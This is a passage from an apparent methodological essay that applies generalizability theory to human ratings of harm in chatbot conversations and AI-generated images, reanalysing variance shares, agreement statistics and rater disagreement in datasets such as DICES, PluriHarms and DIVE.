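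All three explanations can produce the same interaction between raters and the people they assess, so a variance component doesn't show which is right, but further evidence can help. If disagreement shrinks after raters agree on what a term means, it probably came from inadequate training. If scores change with the order of the videos, something irrelevant is influencing the raters. If raters keep their opinions after a second viewing and give reasons that others recognize as relevant, the disagreement is more likely to reflect a meaningful difference.

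Industrial psychologists had a sharper version of this argument over job performance, where the definition of error affects how useful a hiring test appears. Suppose test scores correlate at 0.25 with supervisors' ratings of the people hired. Unreliable ratings weaken this correlation, so psychologists divide it by the square root of the ratings' reliability to estimate how well the test predicts actual performance. If disagreement between supervisors counts as error, and two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.35. If only a supervisor's inconsistency over time counts as error, and repeated ratings by the same supervisor correlate at 0.80, it is 0.28.

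Murphy and DeShon (2000) argued in *Interrater Correlations Do Not Estimate the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings* that raters aren't interchangeable in the way that two versions of the same test are meant to be. Two supervisors may see different parts of someone's work, and may have different reasons for giving a high rating, such as encouraging a new employee or avoiding an argument. Their disagreement is then partly systematic, so it's a mistake to treat all of it as random error. Agreement doesn't establish accuracy either, because two supervisors who share a prejudice will agree without either being right. Murphy and DeShon favoured generalizability theory because it lets a researcher model these influences separately.

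In *Reliability Is Not Validity and Validity Is Not Reliability*, Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000) replied that this confuses validity with reliability. Validity covers why supervisors give the ratings they do, including whether prejudice affects them. Reliability concerns whether another equally qualified supervisor would have given the same rating. If not, an employee's score depends partly on who their boss is. That part doesn't reflect the employee's general performance, even if the boss is sincere, so an employer who wants to measure general performance has to count it as error.

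Schmidt and colleagues are right if the score is supposed to hold for any qualified supervisor. Raters are then a random facet, and generalizability theory also counts their individual opinions as error. But Murphy and DeShon are right that this is a choice about the universe of generalization, and that a correlation between raters doesn't justify it by itself. If an employee will only ever work for one manager, that manager's settled opinion may be what the employer needs to know.

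The argument about supervisors seeing different work doesn't apply well to harm ratings, since all the raters usually read the same conversation. But legitimate disagreement is arguably more likely with harm ratings, because a slur or a threat can affect some readers and not others.

### What carries over to harm labels

A harm study can use the crossed design too. If the Argentine organization had asked several peers to score the same few lessons, it could have distinguished severe scoring from weak teaching. A labelling company can distinguish severe raters from harmful conversations by having its raters score a shared set of conversations, like the 70 reference comments in Measuring Hate Speech.

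The finding that adding tasks helps more than adding raters can carry over to measuring how safe a chatbot is, with prompts in place of tasks. If the chatbot's safety varies from prompt to prompt as much as pupils' performance varied from task to task, having more people rate the same 20 replies will achieve little. But a developer who needs a label for one particular conversation can make it more dependable only by collecting more ratings of that conversation.

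School averages show the trade-off for chatbots more clearly. In the California data, differences between schools accounted for 7% of the variance. Ranking schools with a coefficient of 0.80 would take 100 pupils per school and five tasks, or 25 pupils per school and ten tasks. Measuring each school's level with the same dependability would take 100 pupils per school and 12 tasks.

Shavelson and colleagues also warn against reducing task variance by making the tasks more alike, because similar tasks might represent the subject less well. A safety benchmark made of 500 rewordings of one request for a weapon recipe would have the same problem. It might give very consistent scores without testing how the chatbot responds to someone in a mental health crisis.

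These studies show why a developer should state the universe before collecting ratings. A universe of trainable raters suits scoring science notebooks, but for harm ratings, it would exclude anyone who still found a conversation threatening after a trainer had explained that it wasn't. That may be reasonable when the label is meant to apply a company's policy, but it would defeat the purpose of studying how the public reacts.

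### Where the analogy fails

Examiners usually share a professional standard. In the mathematics study, the researchers gave ten people a certification test, compared their scores with a master score, and excluded the one who did badly. This works because mathematics educators can establish what counts as an error in a lesson. Members of the public who rate a joke about religion have no master score to match, and a researcher who excludes those furthest from the majority may be removing the people the joke offends. Moderators who apply a written policy are closer to examiners. Clinicians who rate a chatbot's replies to patients fall in between, since they share professional training but may have no agreed rule for what a chatbot should do.

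Educational researchers can also check ratings against later outcomes. The MET project measured teachers in one year using a combination of observations, student surveys and their earlier students' test gains. The next year, it randomly assigned classes among teachers of the same grade and subject in each school. On average, teachers who had scored higher produced larger gains, and the differences were about as large as predicted. A written test of teachers' knowledge about how children learn a subject failed a similar check, and the project left it out of the combined measure.

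Even this gives only limited support for the observations themselves. When the measures were weighted to best predict gains on state tests, observations received only 2 to 9% of the weight, and earlier gains on the same tests received most of the rest. Medical examinations have a similar limitation. Bloch and Norman call them a substitute for monitoring the care doctors later provide, which is rarely practical to measure in full.

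Some harm ratings can be checked in a comparable way. Chemists could find out whether a chatbot's instructions for making a poison would work, and if they did, a rater who called them harmless would be wrong. But no similar test can show whether a remark was demeaning. Researchers could ask more people from the group it was about to find out how many object, but those answers would also be ratings, with the same questions about who gave them and why.

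## Variance in existing datasets of harm ratings

Published analyses of harm ratings report shares of variance from 2% to 60%. Much of that spread arises because the analyses use different numerators and denominators, so readers have to convert the figures to a common denominator before comparing them. None of the analyses below estimates all five components of the model (item, group, rater, item-by-group and residual).

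### DICES

The 350 conversations in the crossed part of DICES come from people asked to provoke LaMDA, a Google chatbot, into unsafe replies. A quarter of the conversations concern race, 18% politics and 14% gender or sex. Experts judged 40% of them benign and 20% each "debatable", "moderate" and "extreme" harm. Ordinary chatbot traffic is mostly harmless, so variance shares from DICES don't apply to it.

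Homan and colleagues' Bayesian models explained 60.4% of the variance, but that figure covers conversations, individual raters and demographics together, so we can't tell from it how much demographics matter.

A 2025 many-facet Rasch analysis of the crossed part compared three groups of raters. The 21 Asian raters called conversations unsafe 39.1% of the time, the 25 White raters 28.7% and the other 58 raters 33.9%. Asian raters were thus 36% more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, but the differences among the three groups, weighted by group size, account for only about 0.5% of the variance in the yes/no answers.

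The analysis models the log-odds of an "unsafe" rating using the rater's race and gender, the topic, and the interactions of race and gender with topic, with random effects for raters and conversations. For conversations about gender and sex, the reference topic, the estimated log-odds are 1.05 lower for White raters than for Asian raters (standard error 0.47). Because of the interactions, this estimate applies only to that topic. The estimated gap for health conversations is 0.37.

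The analysis concludes that racial differences depend on the topic, but the evidence for this is weak. With seven topics and three groups, the model has 12 race-by-topic terms. The analysis highlights one with a p-value below 0.05 and two more below 0.1, which is close to what chance would produce. The published fit statistics also imply that the model used about 10,000 of the 36,400 ratings. (AIC and BIC, two measures of fit, differ by an amount that depends only on the number of parameters and the number of ratings. Here the difference is 216.3, which with 30 parameters gives 10,000 ratings.)

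The model's formula has no term for age. The analysis reports only modest age effects, but most of the White raters are older, so age may explain part of the gap between White and Asian raters, as it may for the lynching-tree conversation.

### Diverse teams and larger teams

The same analysis simulated teams of three to ten raters, using 12 mixtures of Asian, White and other raters, and concluded that diversity makes a team more reliable. Across the simulated teams, diversity and reliability had a correlation of 0.579. But the more diverse teams also tended to be larger, and reliability rose steadily with size:

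| Team size | Mean reliability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 62.2% |
| 6 | 65.8% |
| 8 | 69.0% |
| 9 | 69.5% |
| 10 | 70.3% |

Across these five averages, size and reliability correlate at 0.99. If diversity and size correlated at about 0.6, size could account for nearly all of the 0.579, even if the mix of raters had no effect.

A fair test would compare teams of the same size, but the published results allow only a limited comparison of this kind. A team of three Asian raters, two White raters and three others is as balanced as a team of eight can be, and it reached 70.1%, about one point above the average for its size, whereas going from three raters to ten added eight points. The reported p-value, below 0.01, is also too low. With 12 mixtures, a correlation of 0.579 has a p-value of about 0.05. The analysis may have counted each mixture four times, once for each simulated topic.

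It is also unclear what the simulation measured. According to its description, it calculated reliability from pairs of raters, but average agreement between pairs shouldn't rise when a team grows or when groups are mixed. In the invented table, scores from two members of the same group correlate at 0.56 and scores from members of different groups at 0.33, so pairs agree less on average in a mixed team than in a team from one group.

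Diversity can still improve a team's average score, depending on whose opinion the score should represent. Using the components from the invented table, these are the generalizability coefficients for four raters:

| Team | As a measure of A and B together | As a measure of B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two from A, two from B | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Four from B | 0.67 | 0.83 |

A developer who wants to know what both groups think should recruit from both, because four raters from group B would miss reactions specific to group A. The argument for diversity therefore depends on which groups the developer wants to generalize to, and the simulation adds little to it.

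### PluriHarms

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, asked 100 people in the United States to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer each of 150 prompts. Every rater judged every prompt, so the design is crossed. The raters also completed questionnaires about their demographics, moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI.

Separate regressions gave these shares of the variance in ratings:

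- Features of the prompts, such as the kinds of harm and the human values involved, explained 27.3%.
- Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%.
- Traits and their interactions with one another explained 6.9%.

The last figure includes terms such as education combined with empathy, which account for some kinds of people rating more severely across all prompts. It doesn't include interactions between traits and prompts, so it isn't an estimate of the item-by-group component.

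The 27.3% isn't the item component either, because two prompts with the same coded features can still differ in how harmful people find them. Li and colleagues also predicted the ratings from a language model's internal activations, which capture more of a prompt's wording, and explained 39.1%. Differences between prompts therefore probably account for at least that much.

### Why borderline prompts change the shares

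Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that people were likely to disagree about. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, one for each level of harm from benign to unambiguously harmful. An algorithm then picked 150 prompts, aiming to take 84% from the middle five levels. If it had drawn equally from all 11 levels, the variance in intended harm would have been about three times as large.

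Suppose that an evenly spread set of prompts had an item variance of 6, a rater variance of 1 and a residual variance of 3. Cutting the item variance to a third changes every share:

| Prompts | Items | Raters | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Mostly borderline | 33% | 17% | 50% |

The raters' share rises by more than half, although nobody has become more or less severe.

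Borderline prompts also increase disagreement among raters. In PluriHarms, ratings varied most for prompts with intermediate to high intended harm. Raters had much less room to differ on the clear-cut prompts that Li and colleagues added as a check, where ratings averaged 92 for harmful prompts and 7 for benign ones. In a more ordinary mixture of prompts, prompt features would therefore probably explain a larger share of the variance, and rater traits a smaller share.

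### How much of the trait share could be chance

Li and colleagues found that raters who had more experience of online toxicity or used social media more gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. They describe the 2.3% as small but systematic, noting that most of the variation is between prompts and that most of the traits were statistically significant.

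These significance tests overstate the evidence for trait effects. The model for traits has random effects for prompts but none for raters, so it treats 150 ratings from one person as 150 independent observations of people with that person's education or politics. There are only 100 independent observations of how traits relate to ratings, one per rater.

With so few raters, even irrelevant traits explain some of the differences between them. Ten random traits would explain about 10% of the variance between 100 people, and the 24 predictors in the model with interactions would explain about 24% even if they were all irrelevant. If raters accounted for 20% of the total variance, these shares would be 2% and 5% of the total, close to the published 2.3% and 6.9%. The 20% is an assumption because PluriHarms has no published rater component, but two other datasets below show a similar share. The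 42 prompt features would also explain some variance by chance, because they describe only 150 prompts.

Other results in the same paper show that the raters did differ in lasting ways. GPT-4.1 predicted a rater's scores for 50 prompts with an average error of 19.6 points when given that rater's scores for the other 100, and 25.4 points when given the average scores of all raters instead. Some of the improvement could come from information about how severe the rater was or how they used the scale, but it can't come from random slips.

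### Interactions between traits and prompts

Li and colleagues tested trait-by-prompt interactions in a further model and found 21 significant ones. For example, White raters and more liberal raters both gave more weight to harm to children than other raters did, and older raters gave less weight to psychological harm.

Each of these effects is small. The largest effect changes a rating by 0.036 standard deviations when both the trait and the prompt feature are one standard deviation above average. Together, the 21 terms explain about 1% of the variance (the sum of their squared coefficients), if they are roughly uncorrelated.

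This is the closest any of these studies comes to an item-by-group component, although it probably misses much of that component. It can detect that one group objects more to prompts about children in general, but not that a group objects to one particular prompt for a reason the coded features don't cover.

### Eight datasets with cultural information

Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that record both raters' demographics and where the raters come from, and found eight. Besides age, gender and ethnicity, they examined cultural zones, which group countries by their residents' answers to the World Values Survey and by their history. The Philippines, for instance, is in the Latin America zone.

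The base model for each dataset had random effects for items and raters. Adding demographics reduced the rater variance by 5.25% on average, and adding cultural zones instead reduced it by 5.08%. Each addition significantly improved the model in six of the eight datasets, though not the same six.

These are shares of the differences in severity between raters, not of all the variance in ratings. The base models for five of the datasets make it possible to convert one into the other:

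| Dataset | Items | Raters | Residual | Demographics: share of rater variance | Demographics: share of total | Zones: share of rater variance | Zones: share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE (images) | 22% | 21% | 57% | 8.9% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| D3 (social media) | 22% | 22% | 56% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| DICES, 990-conversation part | 19% | 42% | 39% | 7.4% | 3.1% | 7.6% | 3.2% |
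| CREHate (hate speech) | 53% | 7% | 41% | 5.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| CulturalFrames (images) | 11% | 40% | 49% | 4.4% | 1.8% | 18.4% | 7.4% |

(The last three rows use the latent scale, because the ratings are yes/no. The DICES model covers the 306 conversations for which experts had rated the degree of harm. It and the CulturalFrames model also remove some differences between items before calculating the variances.)

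Demographics explain similar shares of rater variance in CREHate and the DICES sample. But they explain about eight times as much of the total variance in DICES, where raters differ far more in how severely they judge. Averaging the rater-variance figures hides this difference.

Leaving out CulturalFrames also lowers the average for cultural zones from 5.1% to 3.2%. In that dataset, raters from each culture judged a separate set of images, so more severe ratings from one culture could reflect either stricter raters or more stereotyped images. The dataset's 18.4%, the largest figure in the table, is therefore also the least trustworthy.

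In DICES, the 7.4% for demographics is hard to interpret too, because the demographic model has 11 extra coefficients for only 119 raters. Fitting 11 irrelevant predictors would be expected to lower the estimated rater variance by about 9%. Saakyan and colleagues' test allows for the number of coefficients, however, and still favours the demographic model. The cultural result doesn't have the problem of many coefficients, because it rests on a single difference, between raters in India and in the United States.

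For a conversation that experts had called debatable, the model gives a typical American rater a 28% chance of answering "unsafe" and a typical Indian rater a 53% chance. But individuals within each country vary so much that a randomly chosen American rater would be more severe than a randomly chosen Indian rater about a third of the time.

### Group differences over images

DIVE contains 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts. Its raters lived in Britain or the United States but were born in about 50 countries. In Saakyan and colleagues' model, Black raters scored the images 0.31 points higher than East Asian raters on the scale from 0 to 4, after allowing for age and gender. South Asian raters scored them 0.15 points higher and White raters 0.14 points lower, but both differences could plausibly be zero. Women gave scores 0.25 points higher than men did, while age made almost no difference.

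People with the same demographics differed more than this, with a standard deviation of 0.57 points in their severity. A randomly chosen woman would be more severe than a randomly chosen man of the same age and ethnicity about 62% of the time.

Culture and ethnicity overlap in this dataset. Raters born in the African-Islamic zone scored images 0.33 points higher than those born in English-speaking countries. Adding demographics to the model reduced this difference to 0.18 points, and cultural zones as a whole then no longer improved the predictions. But in six of the other datasets, Saakyan and colleagues found that zones still improved predictions after demographics were included.

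### Items that one quadrant finds unsafe

The models above measure overall severity, so Saakyan and colleagues used another method to look for items on which cultures disagree. They divided countries into four quadrants by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression. They called an item "culturally sensitive" if only one quadrant found it unsafe.

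The calculation has four steps:

1. Count how many raters from each quadrant judged the item and how many called it unsafe. On a multi-point scale, any score above the lowest usually counts as "unsafe".
2. Leave out quadrants with fewer than three raters, and generally those whose raters all share the same gender, age group or ethnicity.
3. For each remaining quadrant, calculate the probability that a majority of its population would call the item unsafe, starting from a flat prior.
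4. Multiply one quadrant's probability of a majority for "unsafe" by the probabilities that each of the others has no such majority. Flag the item if the result is above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant.

One D3 comment expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did. The probability that a majority would find it offensive is 0.002 in the secular quadrant and 0.984 in the traditional one, so the score is 0.984 × 0.998 = 0.98.

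CulturalFrames had to be left out because different cultures judged different images, and PRISM because each person rated only their own conversations. In four of the six remaining datasets, the rule flagged between 10.9% and 13.9% of items. The other two had few usable items. The average share flagged across all six was 10.5%, which fell to 3.4% with a threshold of 0.7 and to 0.4% with a threshold of 0.9.

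### Chance and severity among the flagged items

Some items would be flagged even if the quadrants had identical views, because small panels from the same population often reach different majorities. Suppose two groups of eight raters judge each item, both groups have the same true proportion who would object, and these proportions are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items. Here is how often the rule would flag an item, next to the results for D3, which has about 30 raters per item across its quadrants:

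| Threshold | Flagged by chance in the invented case | Flagged in D3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 10.9% |
| 0.6 | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 0.7 | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.8 | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The match is partly luck, because D3 has up to four quadrants of unequal size and its items are less evenly spread. But it shows that flags at roughly the published rate could appear without any cultural disagreement. Saakyan and colleagues varied the thresholds but did not report how many flags to expect by chance. They could estimate this by shuffling the quadrant labels among the raters and repeating the procedure, as GRASP does for its agreement index.

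The rule also doesn't separate severity from disagreement about particular items. If one quadrant is more severe about everything, it will reach a majority for "unsafe" on many borderline items where the others fall just short. This seems to have happened often. In each of the four larger datasets, the quadrant with the highest overall severity produced more than half the flags:

| Dataset | Most severe quadrant | Its share of flagged items |
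|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Traditional, survival | 85 of 123 |
| DICES, 990-conversation part | Traditional, survival | 107 of 130 |
| D3 | Traditional, survival | 289 of 485 |
| CREHate | Secular, survival | 92 of 174 |

To find the items that cultures really see differently, an analyst would need to adjust for each quadrant's severity and then test whether the remaining gaps exceed chance.

Saakyan and colleagues interpret the 10% as the rate at which a culturally narrow panel would wrongly label items safe. This overstates the effect of leaving out one quadrant. In D3, excluding the raters from traditional, survival countries would lose 289 of 4,453 items (6.5%), while excluding those from secular, survival countries would lose 12 (0.3%). The 10.9% is the sum of the losses from four different panels. It is also a share of all the items the rule could assess, whereas a false negative rate is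 a share of only the unsafe ones.

These objections don't show that cultural splits are rare. Taken on its own, the split over the church comment is hard to attribute to chance, and only an enormous difference in severity could explain it. But the researchers chose that comment as an example from several thousand.

### How small averages can hide large splits

Suppose two groups of equal size rate many conversations, and half of all the answers are "unsafe". On nine out of ten conversations, the same percentage of each group answers "unsafe". On the rest, 30% of one group and 70% of the other do.

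The two groups would give opposite majority labels on a tenth of the conversations. If the same group always objects more on these, its overall rate of objection is only 4 percentage points higher. That difference in severity accounts for 0.16% of the variance in answers, and the item-by-group interaction for another 1.4%. If each group were stricter on half of these conversations, the overall difference would disappear, and demographics would explain nothing in a model without an item-by-group term.

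Part of the reason is that yes/no answers vary a lot between individuals. Even for the lynching-tree conversation, where 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters objected, the difference between the two groups explains only about 11% of the variance in their answers. A gap between groups can therefore matter to the people in those groups even when it explains little of the variance.

Effects can also cancel out between subgroups. In Saakyan and colleagues' analysis of D3, women's offensiveness ratings were on average only 0.03 points higher than men's, but they were 0.26 points higher in English-speaking countries and 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone, which includes China. D3 was the only dataset where allowing demographic effects to vary by culture clearly improved the model. It was also the only one whose raters were recruited to balance age and gender within each zone, so the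 other datasets may have been unable to show such differences.

### Comparing the published figures

| Analysis | Design | Model | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homan and colleagues | Both parts of DICES | Bayesian multilevel, with conversations, raters and demographics | Total variance | 60.4% for all effects together |
| Rasch analysis of DICES | 104 raters crossed with 350 conversations | Logistic, with race, gender and topic | Answers within each group | 39.1% unsafe among Asian raters, 28.7% among White raters |
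| Li and colleagues, prompts | 100 raters crossed with 150 prompts | Linear, with random effects for raters | Total variance | 27.3% |
| Li and colleagues, traits | Same | Linear, with random effects for prompts | Total variance | 2.3%, or 6.9% with trait-by-trait interactions |
| Saakyan and colleagues, severity | Eight datasets, crossed, nested or partly overlapping | Multilevel, with items and raters | Rater variance | 5.25% for demographics, 5.08% for zones |
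| Saakyan and colleagues, items | Six datasets | Majorities within quadrants | Items with at least two usable quadrants | About 10% flagged |

The 2.3% in PluriHarms is a share of the total variance, whereas the 5.25% average for demographics across the eight datasets is a share of the rater variance. If raters accounted for a fifth of the variance in PluriHarms, as they do in DIVE and D3, the 2.3% would be about 12% of the rater variance, more than twice the average across the eight datasets. The comparison still wouldn't be exact, because Li and colleagues included psychological traits and chose borderline prompts.

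The main gap in these results is that none of them estimates the item-by-group component. Homan and colleagues' models leave it out. The Rasch analysis uses seven topics instead of individual conversations, and Li and colleagues use coded features instead of individual prompts. Saakyan and colleagues count the items on which quadrants appear to differ, but don't estimate how much of the variance those differences cause.

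In the crossed part of DICES and in PluriHarms, the same people from several groups judged every item, so an analyst could fit the five-part model to the existing ratings in either dataset. Only separating personal judgment from noise would require new ratings.

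## When agreement supports validity and when it hides disagreement

Raters may agree about harm because they all see the same harm, but they may also agree because they learned the same written policy or come from the same background. Agreement can also be high because the developer dropped the raters who disagreed, chose items that hardly anyone could disagree about, or built a dataset in which nearly every item deserves the same label.

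| Cause of high agreement | Trace in the variance components | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared perception of harm | Large item component, with small rater, group and item-by-group components in a varied pool | Ask untrained people from other groups to rate the same items |
| Training on a written policy | The same | Ask untrained people for their own view, and look at items the policy doesn't mention |
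| Homogeneous pool | Item-by-group variance counts as item variance | Have a second group rate some of the items |
| Removal of dissenting raters | Small rater component and residual | Put the removed raters back and recalculate |
| Extreme items | Item component far larger than all the others | Recalculate using borderline items only |
| One dominant label | Small item share despite high percent agreement | Report agreement on the rarer label separately |

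Raters can agree on which items are harmful because they share a perception of harm or because they follow the same written policy. Distinguishing the two requires ratings from people outside the panel who have never read the policy. If their ratings are nearly the same as the panel's, the policy probably describes a common view. If not, the trained raters' agreement shows only that they can follow the policy.

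### Raters from one group

Suppose a developer hires four raters, all from group B in the worked example. The variance of an item's average score is then 4.00, with 2.00 from items, 1.33 from item-by-group and 0.67 from the residual. With no other group to compare, the developer can't separate group B's particular reactions from differences between the conversations, so the generalizability coefficient appears to be (2.00 + 1.33) ÷ 4.00 = 0.83. The coefficient for generalizing across groups is 2.00 ÷ 4.00 = 0.50.

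If the labels are used in a filter with a fixed threshold, differences in how severely raters judge also count as error. The dependability coefficient appears to be 0.77 but is 0.40 across groups.

Adding raters from group B makes the panel's apparent reliability more misleading. As the panel grows, the apparent generalizability coefficient approaches 1, but the coefficient across groups never exceeds 0.60. One rater from each of four groups would raise the coefficient across groups to 0.67 with four ratings per item.

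The developer couldn't detect the problem from B's ratings alone, but could do so by having a second group rate only some of the conversations. Scores from the second group would correlate less with B's scores than scores within B correlate with one another.

Raters can also share a background that isn't demographic, such as working for the same labelling company or belonging to the same profession. They may also all be language models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that language models' answers to workplace surveys varied about half as much as people's and were more internally consistent, but that this did not guarantee valid answers.

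### Dropping raters and choosing items

In one of the invented ten-rater panels, two raters always voted "unsafe", two always voted "safe", and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.30. If the developer drops those four as unreliable, the remaining six agree on every item and alpha rises to 1.00, even though no rater has changed their mind and the majority labels stay the same.

Some raters do deserve removal. In *Whose View of Safety?*, the paper that introduced DIVE, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) mixed five plainly harmless images, such as a photo of a dog, into each session and expected raters to mark them "not at all harmful". They also flagged people who finished in under 20 minutes or who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times in a session of about 50 images. This last rule was needed because someone who clicks "not harmful" every time passes every check that uses a harmless image. But a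 sincerely lenient rater would give the same answers. Rastogi and colleagues reviewed the flagged raters by hand and could keep those whose comments showed that they were paying attention, so they were less likely to remove people for their opinions.

Repeat ratings would help, because a lenient person with settled views should give mostly the same answers a few weeks later. The developer can also publish the variance components with and without the removed raters.

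The choice of items can change agreement just as much. DIVE took its images from Adversarial Nibbler, a larger collection in which five raters trained on a safety policy had judged each image. On 78% of the full collection, either all five called the image unsafe or none did. Rastogi and colleagues preferred images that had split these raters, and on the 1,000 they selected, the figure is 42%, calculated from the same raters' original judgments.

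### The prevalence problem

Suppose two raters each label 95% of harmful conversations and 95% of harmless ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of conversations whether harm is common or rare, but their kappa will depend heavily on how common it is:

| Conversations that are harmful | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Cohen's kappa | If one rater says "unsafe", chance that the other does |
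|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 50.0% | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| 2% | 90.5% | 87.3% | 0.25 | 30% |

This is the prevalence problem of kappa. The low value is informative, although researchers often treat it as a defect because the raters are equally accurate in both rows. When only 2% of conversations are harmful, 72% of a rater's "unsafe" labels are false alarms. A developer who looked only at the 90.5% agreement would miss this, and one who looked only at the kappa of 0.25 might wrongly blame careless raters. Checking the last column of the table avoids both mistakes.

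In this example, kappa equals the share of variance due to items. It falls because a dataset with few harmful conversations has little item variance.

Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, reports an example based on 400 tweets. Two students who judged offensiveness for themselves agreed on 76.5% of the tweets, with a kappa of 0.52. Another student's labels matched the dataset's original ones on 77% of the tweets, but with a kappa of −0.04. Given these two figures, chance alone would produce about 78% agreement, because both sets of labels put most tweets in the same category. Hou interprets the negative kappa as disagreement beyond chance. But with 400 tweets, its standard error is about 0.1, so it is indistinguishable from zero.

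AI systems' scores can bunch together in the same way. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had language models judge how well AI systems offered emotional support. The safety scores had a generalizability coefficient of only 0.60 because nearly all the systems were close to the maximum. The judges were consistent. On the safety scale, the main judge gave the same score on more than 90% of repeat ratings, and alpha across five judges passed the usual minimum of 0.667. If the variance between systems had been three times as large and the judges had disagreed no more, the coefficient would have been 0.82.

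The judges may well be right that all these systems behaved safely in the scenarios, but their scores are a poor basis for ranking the systems. Harder scenarios would show whether the systems really are similar or the test was too easy.

### When more agreement lowers validity

Random error weakens the correlation between a score and what it is supposed to measure, so classical test theory implies that a more reliable test should also be more valid. Jane Loevinger showed in *The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory* (1954) that this is not always true. Suppose every question in an exam is equally difficult, and pupils who can answer one can answer them all. The answers to different questions then agree perfectly, but the total score only divides the pupils into two groups. Answers to questions of varied difficulty would agree less but rank the pupils better.

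The same can happen with yes/no votes about harm. Suppose the harm in a set of conversations is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and two panels of ten raters perceive it without error. In one panel, every rater votes "unsafe" when the harm is above 5. In the other, the raters' cut-offs run from 0.5 to 9.5 in steps of one.

| Panel | Krippendorff's alpha | Correlation between number of "unsafe" votes and harm |
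|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off for everyone | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Ten different cut-offs | 0.27 | Over 0.99 |

In the panel with a single cut-off, a conversation with a harm of 6 and one with a harm of 10 both get ten votes. In the other panel, raters have different cut-offs, so the number of votes reflects how harmful the conversation is. Training raters to share a cut-off therefore suits a filter that blocks everything above 5, where a single rater from the first panel would be enough. But it would spoil a dataset meant to rank conversations by harm, unless the raters use a graded scale.

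### Policy-trained raters and the public

Hou also wrote a labelling policy under which a tweet is toxic only if it targets other people and contains aggression, which raters score by adding up points for things like insults and commands. Two students who applied the policy agreed on 92.5% of the tweets, with a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.52 for the pair who used their own judgment. The policy probably helped, but both trained students were linguists, while the other pair was a linguist and a marketing student, so some of the gain could come from the trained pair's shared background.

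Raters who go by general impressions often mark friendly slang in African American English as offensive. Hou's rule prevents this mistake by exempting slang that isn't aimed at anyone. But under the same rule, raters must treat a tweet as untargeted if it refers to other people only implicitly, as irony often does, so two careful raters would agree that a veiled insult isn't toxic.

Rastogi and colleagues used DIVE to compare the majority label of five policy-trained raters with the most common score from a demographically varied crowd of 637 people. The trained raters and two automated filters missed many of the images that the crowd found harmful because of bias. The trained raters missed fewer of the sexually explicit or violent images. The filters and the trained raters all labeled 307 of the 450 bias images safe, so their agreement is poor evidence that the public would find those images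 harmless.

The comparison exaggerates how much the trained raters miss. When choosing images for DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to even splits, and otherwise tended to favor images that the submitter had called unsafe but most trained raters had not. A majority of the trained raters called 53% of the full collection unsafe, but only 24% of the images in DIVE. The crowd also answered a different question. Each person scored how harmful the image was to them and how harmful others would find it, and the analysis used the higher score.

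The trained raters' demographics are unknown, as Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody can tell whether their training or their backgrounds caused the gap.

The wording of the question also affected how much groups within the crowd differed. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black raters scored harm to themselves an average of 0.43 points higher than White raters did, and harm to others 0.20 points higher. Asking raters to predict other people's reactions may therefore raise agreement by hiding differences in their own reactions.

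### Three psychiatrists

Training doesn't always produce agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health after a 90-minute training session. Each psychiatrist scored every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.09 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.30 for active listening. For severity of harm it was 0.19, which implies that reaching a dependability of 0.80 would require averaging the ratings of about 18 psychiatrists.

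Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists have incompatible clinical philosophies, and doubt that more training would help. Their best evidence comes from the ratings for boundaries, where one psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Rater C explained in an interview that a response deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI. Rater A, whose average was 3.8, was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

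In the variance model, this disagreement about boundaries is mostly a difference in severity. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one rater scoring high whenever others scored low. But a constant gap between raters also makes alpha negative. If one rater always gives a 4 and another always gives a 2, alpha is close to −1, even though neither changes their score from one response to the next. Jafari and colleagues also point out that Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where Rater A gave a 4, but Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses.

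The scoring guide may have caused part of the gap. It describes a 2 as a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as one that states the AI's role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A response that recommends a doctor and doesn't overstep, but never mentions being an AI, fits neither description. Asking about the disclaimer and overstepping separately might remove much of the disagreement, though the psychiatrists could still differ over how much a missing disclaimer matters.

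The harm ratings fit the paper's account less well. Rater C's averages were the highest of the three, at 4.7 and 4.8 on scales where 5 means no harm. Unless Rater C used these scales backwards, this psychiatrist saw the least harm. Jafari and colleagues describe Rater C as the one who saw the most, in keeping with that rater's strictness about boundaries and empathy. All three raters' averages on the harm scales were also 3.9 or above, which left little room for the responses to differ, and that alone lowers an intraclass correlation.

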